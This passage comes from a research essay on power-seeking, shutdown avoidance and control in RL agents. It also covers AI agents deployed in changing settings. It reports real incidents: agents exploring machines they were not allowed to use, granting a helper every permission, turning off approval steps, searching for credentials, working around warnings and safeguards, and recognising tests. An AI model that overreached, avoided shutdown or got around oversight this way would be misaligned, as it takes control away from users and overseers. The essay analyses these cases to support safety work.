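Each term measures how much knowing the actions so far improves a prediction of the current observation when the earlier observations are already known. Empowerment is the largest value of I(A → O) that any agent in a chosen set could achieve in a given environment. Plasticity is the largest value of I(O → A) that any environment in a chosen set could produce in a given agent. Abel and colleagues also generalise directed information so that the actions and observations can come from different stretches of time.

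An agent that always does the same thing has no plasticity. Plasticity here is a measure of behaviour, whereas "loss of plasticity" in neural networks refers to a decline in a network's ability to keep learning.

The definitions treat agent and environment symmetrically, since each receives signals from the other and sends signals back. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. In their example, Alice and Bob play poker, and each is the other's environment. With more chips, Alice can make more bets and so influence Bob more, which increases both her empowerment and his plasticity.

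They then prove that the two capacities can conflict. Over the same stretch of time, an agent's plasticity and empowerment can't add up to more than a certain number of bits, which depends on the length of the stretch and on how many actions and observations are possible. An agent with the maximum of one has none of the other.

Their example is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room, the lever does nothing and a random process sets the light. The lever becomes more reliable from room to room, and in the last room it gives the mouse full control of the light. If the random process drifts over time, a mouse in the first room can follow the drift, while a mouse that stays in the last room learns nothing about it. Taking control can leave an agent ignorant of how the world is changing, which will matter if it loses that control. The conflict between learning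 and control applies only within the same period, so an agent can alternate between them.

Neither measure shows an agent's motive. Empowerment describes what the best agent in the set could do. Capdepuy, whose version Abel and colleagues build on, writes, "The actual controller of the agent is not considered." We can apply the formula to a single agent, but the result still doesn't show whether that agent is trying to take control. In the last room, a mouse that works the lever at random strongly influences the light but has no purpose. A mouse that always keeps the light on scores zero, because a light that never varies carries no information about what the mouse does. An agent that had stopped all change would also score zero, even though its potential empowerment was high.

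The definitions also don't imply that variety makes agents adaptable. Adding environments to the set can never lower an agent's plasticity, but only because plasticity is defined as a maximum over the set.

### Rewarding agents for predictable surroundings

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested whether an agent would learn useful behaviour if its only reward came from avoiding surprise. The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. During each episode, the method keeps a running estimate p of how likely each state is, based on the states the agent has visited so far. The reward for arriving in a state s is

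r = log p(s).

If a light has been on for 90% of the episode, seeing it on gives a reward of log 0.9, or about −0.1, and seeing it off gives log 0.1, or about −2.3. The agent also receives the estimate as an input, so it can plan to make a state familiar and then stay in it.

An agent can easily earn this reward in a quiet world by standing still. Berseth and colleagues therefore chose environments they call unstable, in which disruptive events keep happening unless the agent prevents them. To measure instability, they compared the entropy of the states that three agents visited, which is higher when the states are more varied and unpredictable. In Tetris, the surprise-minimising agent's entropy was 11.9 lower than a random agent's, while a novelty-seeking agent's was only 1.5 higher. They count Tetris as unstable because the first gap is larger. In the Atari game Berzerk, the gaps were 2.9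 and 17.2, so they count it as stable.

By this measure, an environment is unstable if it is disorderly and the agent can reduce the disorder, regardless of how fast it changes. A screen of random static changes constantly, but no agent could make it more or less predictable, so both gaps would be zero.

The surprise-minimising agents learned several skills without any reward for the task. A Tetris board produces new patterns as it fills, so the agents learned to clear rows. They eventually played without losing, matching agents trained on the game's penalty for losing. Novelty-seeking agents got worse at Tetris as they trained, because they built more and more varied piles of blocks. In the shooting game Doom, the surprise-minimising agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it.

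In another task, enemies chased the agent through a house with a safe room at the far end. The doors moved between episodes, so the agent had to search for them and accept more surprise at first to have much less later. This is capability-seeking, but the agents didn't learn it from the surprise-minimising reward alone. They explored too little to find the safe room until Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states.

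These agents responded to change in different ways. They removed disorder by clearing rows in Tetris, avoided it by dodging fireballs, and escaped it by reaching the safe room. Each response reduces surprise, so the reward doesn't distinguish between controlling a source of change and getting away from it.

### The same moving objects, different rewards

Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, separated these responses by hiding part of the environment from the agent. One of their worlds has an empty room and a busy room where particles move about. The agent sees only a small area around it, and can permanently stop any nearby particle by tagging it. They trained agents with different rewards in this same world:

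| What the reward favours | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|
| Unsurprising observations (SMiRL) | Often hide in the empty room |
| Gaining information about the world's hidden state | Find the particles and watch them |
| Beliefs about the hidden state that stay the same | Find the particles and stop them |

The last reward, IC2, is the researchers' own method. It penalises any difference between the agent's current belief about the world and the average of its beliefs over the episode so far. An agent watching a moving particle is penalised because its belief keeps changing, but once the particle stops, the belief can stay the same. The reward doesn't penalise uncertainty itself, so in principle an agent could also avoid the penalty if its beliefs stayed equally vague, but the trained agents still went looking for the particles.

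The pattern was similar in a version of Doom where monsters approach a stationary agent. The agent rewarded for information turned until it found a nearby monster, then kept it in view, while the IC2 agent turned steadily and shot the monsters. In a third world, the IC2 agent froze a bouncing box. An agent whose reward combined stability with information trapped the box against a wall, where it kept bouncing. The researchers suspect that this remaining movement earned the agent extra reward for information.

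Within each world, every agent faced the same amount of change, so the differences between agents came from their rewards. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore warn that several robots with IC2's reward might learn to trap or disable one another, because each would make the world less predictable for the others. They add that such an agent could learn to trap or destroy living things, unless it expected cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more.

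Researchers can also add a preference for stability to an ordinary task reward. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) tested this in energy-control simulations. Agents that received the task reward plus 0.12 times the SMiRL reward produced steadier energy use than agents that received the task reward alone.

In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) used a bandit algorithm to select, before each episode, whether to reward the agent for seeking surprise or for avoiding it. The algorithm favours whichever reward has moved the entropy of the agent's states further from that of a random agent, in either direction. In a maze where nothing moves, it settled on rewarding surprise, and the agent explored until it found the goal. On a large map with flying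 butterflies, it settled on rewarding the avoidance of surprise, and the agent caught more than half of the butterflies, since a caught butterfly no longer moves.

They also varied the density of butterflies on the map, which comes closer than the other experiments here to varying the amount of change during training. More butterflies didn't lead to more control. When there were very few, the agent caught almost all of them. When there were very many, even a random agent caught a lot, so the trained agent learned to distinguish itself by avoiding them. At intermediate densities, training switched back and forth between the two rewards.

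However, the density of moving objects is only a rough substitute for the rate of change, and the reward already made control worthwhile for its own sake. None of these experiments trains agents on an ordinary task at several rates of change and then measures whether they stop the source of the change, stockpile resources or avoid shutdown. They show that agents can learn to control their surroundings when their reward favours stability, but not whether faster change would teach the same thing to an agent whose reward doesn't. The lock example gives only a prediction about that.

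### Rewarding empowerment itself

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximise empowerment in much larger worlds than earlier researchers had managed. Their method trains two policies together. One learns a set of skills whose effects an observer could tell apart. The more of these distinguishable skills the agent can carry out from a state, the higher the method's estimate of that state's empowerment. The other policy receives this estimate as its reward, so it learns to go to states where many of these skills are possible.

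By this measure, an agent that can reliably bring about any of three outcomes has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of empowerment. In the earlier example, the agent would have this much behind the wide door and none behind the narrow door, where it could bring about only one outcome.

The largest test was Crafter, a simplified game similar to Minecraft. The agents collected wood and saplings, built crafting tables and made tools. Early in training, one built a shelter from plants and crafting tables. The agents also learned to dodge and kill enemies, because a dead agent can't influence anything. After a billion steps of training, they completed 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explored without a task reward. Agents rewarded only for each step they stayed alive learned to survive, but didn't learn the more complex crafting.

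These behaviours match the predictions in arguments about power-seeking, but the researchers explicitly rewarded the agents for empowerment. They also chose what the agents should have power over. In Crafter they measured empowerment over the agent's inventory, because an agent rewarded for power over its own health might, for example, learn to lower it. Rewarding an agent for being able to reach many different inventories is close to directly rewarding it for collecting resources. The shelter and the fighting follow less directly from the reward, although each example of behaviour in the paper comes from a single training run.

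In a world with a simulated ant and a football, the ant's behavior depended on which variables Ji and colleagues used to measure empowerment. When they used all 42 variables, including the ant's joints and position, the ant walked to the middle of the arena, where it had the most room to move. When they used only the ball's position, the ant walked to the ball, and its skills sent the ball in different directions.

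Training also resembles the case where a new goal arrives after the agent has chosen a door. One policy moves the agent into position, and then a second policy carries out a randomly drawn skill. Ji and colleagues describe this as gathering empowerment and then spending it. But their agent is rewarded for the estimated number of skills available, whereas an agent with changing tasks would have to learn from its task rewards alone that being ready is useful.

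### Training that can aim at many outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli argue that trained agents will seek power even if nobody rewards it directly. They base this argument on retargetability, which they define precisely.

Suppose a decision-maker chooses between a small set of outcomes A and a larger set B. It is n-retargetable from A to B if every setting that leads it to choose A can be rearranged in n ways that each lead it to choose B. The rearranged settings must be ones the decision-maker could have, and they must all be different, even when they come from different starting settings. Then at least n times as many rearrangements lead it to choose B as lead it to choose A.

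In the paper's example, Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and eat either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is best in two of them and a fruit is best in the other four. Swapping death's utility with either fruit's turns any assignment that favours death into one that favours a fruit, so n is 2. A decision-maker that chooses death whatever its settings isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

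For trained agents, retargetability is a property of the training process, and it requires exploration. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player collects treasure from many rooms. Suppose designers reward an agent for the items it holds at the end. A training method that can explore a few rooms will teach the agent to stay in the first room if the key there is worth more than a sword in a later room, and to leave if we swap the two values. DQN, an older algorithm, couldn't learn to leave the first room, so no change to the items' values could redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, because people want methods that can teach many tasks.

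A changing environment that teaches agents to explore could therefore make this condition easier to meet. However, the theorem compares separate training runs with different rewards. It applies to a single agent with varied goals only if the goal is an input, like the delivery robot's hourly address. The robot's instructions then take the place of the settings, and we can count how many require it to leave the depot. But Thorstad's objection to counting rearranged goals still applies unless the robot's real instructions are about as varied as the rearrangements.

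### Does varied training make shutdown avoidance more likely?

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) applies this theorem to the goals an agent might learn in training. It starts from the fact that many goals can explain the same training behaviour. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that reached it could have learned to pursue either the coin or the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, agents ignored it and ran to the end.

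Krakovna and Kramár then imagine a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Some goals that fit its training make shutting down the best choice. Shutdown happens once, while the agent could return repeatedly to some of the other places it can reach, so under these goals shutdown must have a higher reward than each of those places. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and one such place, the agent does better to carry on and keep visiting that place. The new goal still fits the training, because neither shutdown nor that place appeared in it. With n such places, each goal that favours shutdown gives n goals that favour avoiding it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90% when there are nine places.

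The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal, and training picks it at random from all the goals that fit.
- The environment has a finite number of states and actions, and no state has a negative reward.
- The agent gives enough weight to the future.
- From the unfamiliar situation, the agent can't get back to any state it visited in training.

The last assumption is less likely to hold after varied training, because the more situations an agent has trained in, the less likely it is to meet one that leads only to unfamiliar places. If training has already settled how the agent values most of the places it could go, we can't swap their rewards freely, and with only one usable swap the same count guarantees no more than half. Varied training also rules out some goals. For example, if the coin appears in different places during training, the goal of running to the end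 of the level no longer explains the agent's success.

Fast-changing goals can also weaken the assumption about the future. If an agent cares only about its present goal, a 30% chance per step that the goal will be replaced reduces a discount factor of 1 to 0.7. A place counts in the proof only if the agent's expected number of visits, after discounting, is above one. If the place is five steps away and the agent can stay there, that requires a discount factor above about 0.72, so the place wouldn't count at 0.7.

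But a weaker theorem doesn't make the agent safer. If an agent is trained on a series of tasks with a reward for each, and shutting down in one means missing the rest, training gives it a direct reason to avoid shutdown. This argument doesn't require counting hypothetical goals. If training instead includes shutdowns that bring more reward than carrying on, the same variety of tasks can teach the agent to accept them. Varied training makes the agent's choice depend more on what the designers rewarded and less on goals that training left open. Tarsney's doubts about predicting agents with unknown goals also have less force here, because we know more about the goals.

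### Where POWER lies on a grid

The formal results leave open what a powerful position looks like. In a 2022 series of posts, Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, used Turner and colleagues' definition to calculate POWER for every cell of several grid worlds. At each step the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, and each cell's reward is a random number between 0 and 1.

On a three-by-three grid, the centre has the most POWER and the corners have the least. An agent that looks only one step ahead can choose among three cells from a corner, counting its own, so its POWER there is 3/4. It can choose among four cells from the middle of a side, for a POWER of 4/5, and among five from the centre, for a POWER of 5/6.

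In a maze, the distribution of POWER depends strongly on how far ahead the agent plans. For a short-sighted agent, POWER is high at every junction, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. For a far-sighted agent, it concentrates in a few cells near the middle. One junction near the edge offers as many immediate moves as a central one, but it is at least ten steps from the furthest corner. Every cell is within seven steps of the central junction. The same pattern appeared on an irregular grid with 220 cells.

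This concentration is relative. On the three-by-three grid, an agent that gives almost full weight to the future has a POWER of nearly 9/10 wherever it starts, because it has time to reach the best of the nine cells and stay there. Its position matters more if its goal keeps moving. A new goal in a random cell is on average 1.3 steps from the centre and 2 from a corner. An agent with a fixed goal benefits from this shorter distance only once, but an agent with changing goals can benefit at every change if it returns to the centre in between and doesn't lose too much reward by leaving its current goal early.

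Harris's figures come from calculating the best policy for each of many fixed reward functions. They describe which positions would be useful but don't show what agents learn when their rewards change during training.

Harris also studied grids with two agents that couldn't occupy the same cell, so each agent was a source of change for the other. The two tended to compete for useful positions even when their goals were unrelated. In one case, a far-sighted agent could trap the other in a dead-end corridor by standing at the entrance, but doing so meant giving up its own freedom to move. In the calculations, the position next to the corridor had extra value because it kept this option open, but actually blocking the corridor was worth less than the agent's own freedom.

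## What follows for agents deployed in changing settings?

Harris could calculate which grid positions were useful because he had chosen the grid's rules. Nobody can do that for an agent that runs a shop or answers email. But the results so far depend on a few features of the setting, and anyone deploying an agent can check most of them in advance.

### Two deployments compared

The table describes typical versions of two jobs. In one, an agent fixes bugs in a company's software and loses its memory after each task. In the other, an agent runs a small shop for months and keeps notes. The shop resembles a real one in Project Vend, where Anthropic had an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a shop made up of a refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout iPad. Claudius had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy.

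| Feature | Coding agent, reset after each task | Shop agent with months of memory |
|---|---|---|
| How often the setting changes | Between tasks, rarely during one | Continually, as prices and tastes shift |
| Whether changes are announced | Mostly, since the current code is there to read | Seldom, so the agent has to infer them from sales |
| How long gains last | Until the task ends | Days for a price, months for cash or a good supplier |
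| What the agent remembers | Nothing from earlier tasks | Notes, past orders and customer records |
| How far ahead training rewarded it | One task | Perhaps also one task |
| What a probe costs | A few minutes of computing | Money, or a customer's patience |

The row about training is the easiest to overlook. An agent can run for months even if its training never rewarded an action for benefits that came a month later.

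An invented example shows how these features combine. Comparing suppliers takes the shop agent 20 minutes and saves 5 minutes on each later order, as long as the comparison stays correct. Between orders there is a probability d that it goes out of date. Training gave each order a weight of w relative to the one before. The comparison is worthwhile, by the standard the agent trained on, if

w(1 − d) > 0.8.

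If training counted all orders equally (w = 1), the agent should compare suppliers as long as the results go out of date less than once every five orders. At w = 0.9, the results must last about nine orders on average, and at w = 0.6, comparing suppliers is never worthwhile. Wiping the agent's memory between orders has the same effect as setting d to 1.

The coding agent therefore has no reason to prepare for later tasks, but it should benefit from exploring within a task, because running a test takes little effort and the code mostly doesn't change unless the agent changes it. The shop agent would benefit from comparing suppliers, keeping some cash in reserve and perhaps signing a fixed-price contract, which would prevent price changes. These are inferences about what would benefit the agents. If training ignored rewards after the end of each task, the shop agent will probably invest too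 little.

Project Vend is inconclusive. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared during the second phase, while the business expanded to New York and London. But its staff kept changing the system and gave the agent, Claudius, software for managing customer relations, so the profits may have little to do with what the agent learned for itself.

### Acting on what used to be true

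An agent can do badly in a changing setting because its training was too stable. In the example where two actions swap with probability 0.1 per step and looking subtracts 0.6 from the agent's reward, an agent that tracks the swaps does best by looking every four steps, which earns it an average of about 0.72 per step. An agent trained without swaps looks only once, so over a long life it averages 0.5, the same as guessing.

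Language-model agents make mistakes of this kind. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which a later remark implicitly invalidates an earlier one. For example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The researchers asked each model directly whether the user still cycled, asked for a bicycle maintenance plan as if nothing had happened, and asked for help planning the week's commute. The best model handled 55.2% of such questions correctly. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer ones have since replaced.

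Chao and colleagues report that models often retrieved the update and then failed to act on it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) measured a similar gap in agents that use tools. In its hardest tests, the memory system supplied the latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Outdated records did less consistent harm. Only one memory system showed a loss that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

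In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested what makes a model trust an old note by giving four Qwen3 models a stored note with an outdated value and a current entry with the right one. The three larger models ignored a plain outdated note, while the smallest followed it 19% of the time. The order reversed when the outdated note looked newer than the current entry. In the most misleading version, the largest model followed the note every time and the smallest 63% of the time. In a separate check, the larger models could read the dates correctly, which may be why false dates misled them so badly. All four models have at most 8 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the models companies deploy as agents.

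Memory can also decay without any change in the world. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out that an agent with fixed weights still changes as it accumulates context and can lose facts each time it rewrites its memory. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), which draws on months of coding work with persistent memory, describes a worse case, in which the index or server behind the memory stops working properly and everyone keeps trusting it.

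These studies measured the failures, but none compared models trained under different rates of change, so it is an inference that stable training causes them. The inference has some indirect support. Chao and colleagues observe that most tests of long-term memory reward finding a stored fact. Training a model to do well on such tests would teach it to recall old facts but give it little practice in doubting them.

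### Probing where a probe does harm

The opposite mismatch arises when an agent from a changing world keeps checking in a stable one. An agent that looks every four steps would average 0.85 if the two actions never swapped, though it could earn nearly 1 by looking just once. It would lose 0.15, less than the 0.22 that the other agent lost by not looking.

But the loss grows with the cost of looking. If a look subtracts 6 instead of 0.6, the habit brings the average down to −0.5, far below guessing. In this example, relying on an old observation can never lose more than the right choice is worth, while a misplaced habit of probing loses whatever a probe costs. For a deployed agent, a probe might mean placing a real order or opening somebody else's files. (An agent that could learn the new rate of change and the new cost would drop the habit, so the mismatch needs a habit that experience doesn't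 correct.)

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the closest documented case, which involved an internal model trained for long-running work. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. This one often kept trying and sometimes found ways around the restriction, so OpenAI paused access until it had built better safeguards. In a later replay with those safeguards on, the model detected that a resource it had been using was missing. It then explored other machines belonging to its user and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some belonging to other employees. OpenAI saw no good reason for this behavior but rated the incident low in severity.

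After something in the environment changed, the agent looked for information in places it wasn't supposed to. But OpenAI attributes the new problems to the model's persistence and doesn't compare models trained with more and less change, so we can't tell whether a changing environment taught the agent this behavior.

Other records show agents taking more access than a task requires. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 internal coding tasks. In one task, a user asked for an hourly helper to repair failing code checks. GPT-6 Astra gave the helper every available permission on its connected systems and turned off the approval step for individual actions. Overall, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6 Astra searched for credentials more often.

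The hourly helper is the closest to stockpiling, because its permissions would stay available for later runs. In OpenAI's other published examples, the agent took extra access to finish the task it was already doing. That isn't capability-seeking in the strict sense, since the agent gave up no present reward. OpenAI attributes the overreach to models being too eager to complete tasks and assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. This can happen even in an unchanging environment.

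Overreach doesn't rise steadily from one model to the next, either. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, but that GPT-6 Astra did so less often. Astra could have improved partly because it was better at recognizing tests. Its reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded those tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

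In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on that card, highlights signs that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safeguards to complete a task.

### When permission goes out of date

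A single event can justify both the worry that agents adapt too little and the worry that they acquire too much. Suppose a user lets an agent edit a shared document on Monday and considers the editing finished on Tuesday. If the agent edits it again on Wednesday, it exceeds its authority because its belief about that authority is outdated.

OpenAI tested for this in its "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and handles recurring work across email, Slack and other services. In one evaluation, the scope of a task or the agent's permissions changed partway through. The agents responded properly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. Seventeen is a small sample, though, and an agent that failed 16% of the time would still pass all 17 about one time in 20.

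In a second evaluation, the agents had to work out more for themselves. Each agent did an initial task, five or ten related tasks and then a final one, and what it could do often changed between tasks without the user saying so. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of episodes with five intermediate tasks, and 19.7% of those with ten, for going beyond the intended scope, for example by carrying information from one task to an unrelated one. None of the violations was severe.

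Agents also have more chances to go wrong in longer episodes. If every task carried the same independent risk of a flag, going from seven tasks to twelve would raise the rate from 8.6% to about 14%. The measured rate was higher, which would fit a build-up of outdated assumptions, but OpenAI didn't test that explanation.

The length of the job mattered less in other tests. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated time budgets ranging from four minutes to a year and counted how often it tried to get around a warning. The rate was 17.2% at four minutes and 15.0% at a year. OpenAI cautions that the model spent less simulated time on tasks in the one-year setting, so it may have tried less. Even so, the results agree with the earlier point that a long deployment doesn't by itself give an agent a long horizon.

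### What can deployers change, and at what cost?

Supplying current information is the remedy for outdated beliefs with the best measured support. In Hu and Ramachandran's tests, adding metadata to the notes improved accuracy for all four models, and the larger ones gained most. When the researchers resolved the conflict before the model saw it, accuracy was nearly perfect at every model size. Similarly, most models in Wang and colleagues' benchmark did better when evidence stayed in view. An agent that has current information also has less reason to probe, although these studies didn't measure whether it probes less where probing does harm.

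Someone, or another program, has to keep track of what is current, and a wrong date can be worse than no date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes one attempt to automate this. ChatGPT's saved memories used to go stale, so a user back from Singapore might still get dinner suggestions for Singapore. A background process now revises the memories as time passes, for example by changing "You're going to Singapore in July" into a record of a past trip. This works well for changes that follow the calendar. A change such as a broken leg is harder to handle, because the system has to work out which other memories the injury affects.

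Deployers can easily announce changes they make themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, measured the effect of a clear boundary in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The model often considered that the setting might be simulated, so both rates could differ in real use.

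However, a shopkeeper can't announce a change in customers' tastes without knowing about it. Early warning of a new goal could also backfire, because an agent that cares only about its present goal would have time to protect it. This risk is an inference from theory, and the developers' documents discussed here report no such case.

Clearing an agent's memory removes outdated beliefs along with everything else it has learned. Li and colleagues measured the loss in their text games by comparing agents that kept a full record of earlier episodes with agents that started afresh each time. Kimi K3 averaged 48.0 points with the record and 31.9 without it, and Claude Opus 5 averaged 48.2 and 36.6. Without a record, Kimi K3 did not improve much from episode to episode, and Opus 5 got slightly worse.

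Keeping only a summary is a compromise with mixed results. Kimi K3 learned best from complete records, while Opus 5 scored higher with two of the methods that condense experience into lessons or instructions. Condensing can also preserve a mistake. After one failed attempt to make a gem, a method called EvoTest added a rule to Opus 5's instructions that excluded many other combinations, including one that would have worked. With the full record, the agent could have rechecked the evidence.

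*PACMI* (2026) proposes a more selective approach, which links each memory to the ones it depends on so that new evidence can invalidate a whole chain. It keeps the old entries as history because some remain useful. An agent also has to keep its standing instructions while revising its facts. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. Wiping everything would also remove the instructions, unless the deployer supplied them again.

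Clearing an agent's memory also doesn't remove what the agent has acquired elsewhere. The hourly helper would keep running with all its permissions even if the agent that set it up no longer remembered it.

Shortening the horizon over which an agent is rewarded, which lowers w in the supplier example, discourages useful preparation as well as stockpiling. When Jiang and colleagues trained models to reflect on failed attempts, the reward for each reflection came from the next attempt. A horizon of one attempt would not have rewarded the model for writing a helpful reflection.

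Shortening the horizon can change an agent's habits only during training. Limiting a finished agent to short sessions doesn't change the habits it has already learned. A shorter training horizon might also do little about the overreach documented so far, because in most of the examples the extra access helped with the task at hand. It should have more effect on stockpiling for future tasks, but there is much less evidence that agents do this.

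Limiting permissions works on both kinds of overreach, since an agent can't misuse access it doesn't have. Requiring approval for important actions is a milder version. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult workplace tests, a policy telling the model when to ask before acting cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, because it was already low.

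Tight limits interrupt agents and make them less useful. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately strict and has since been adjusting them to reduce unnecessary stops. Agents under tight limits also run into more barriers, and some models look for ways around them. In another of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around a warning in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%.

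An agent would gain less from collecting permissions that expire at the end of a task, because it couldn't use them later. But expiry also changes the agent's environment. OpenAI's long-running model started exploring when a resource disappeared, and an agent whose access has just run out might do the same. Telling the agent that its access has ended, and giving it a way to ask for more, should make that less likely.
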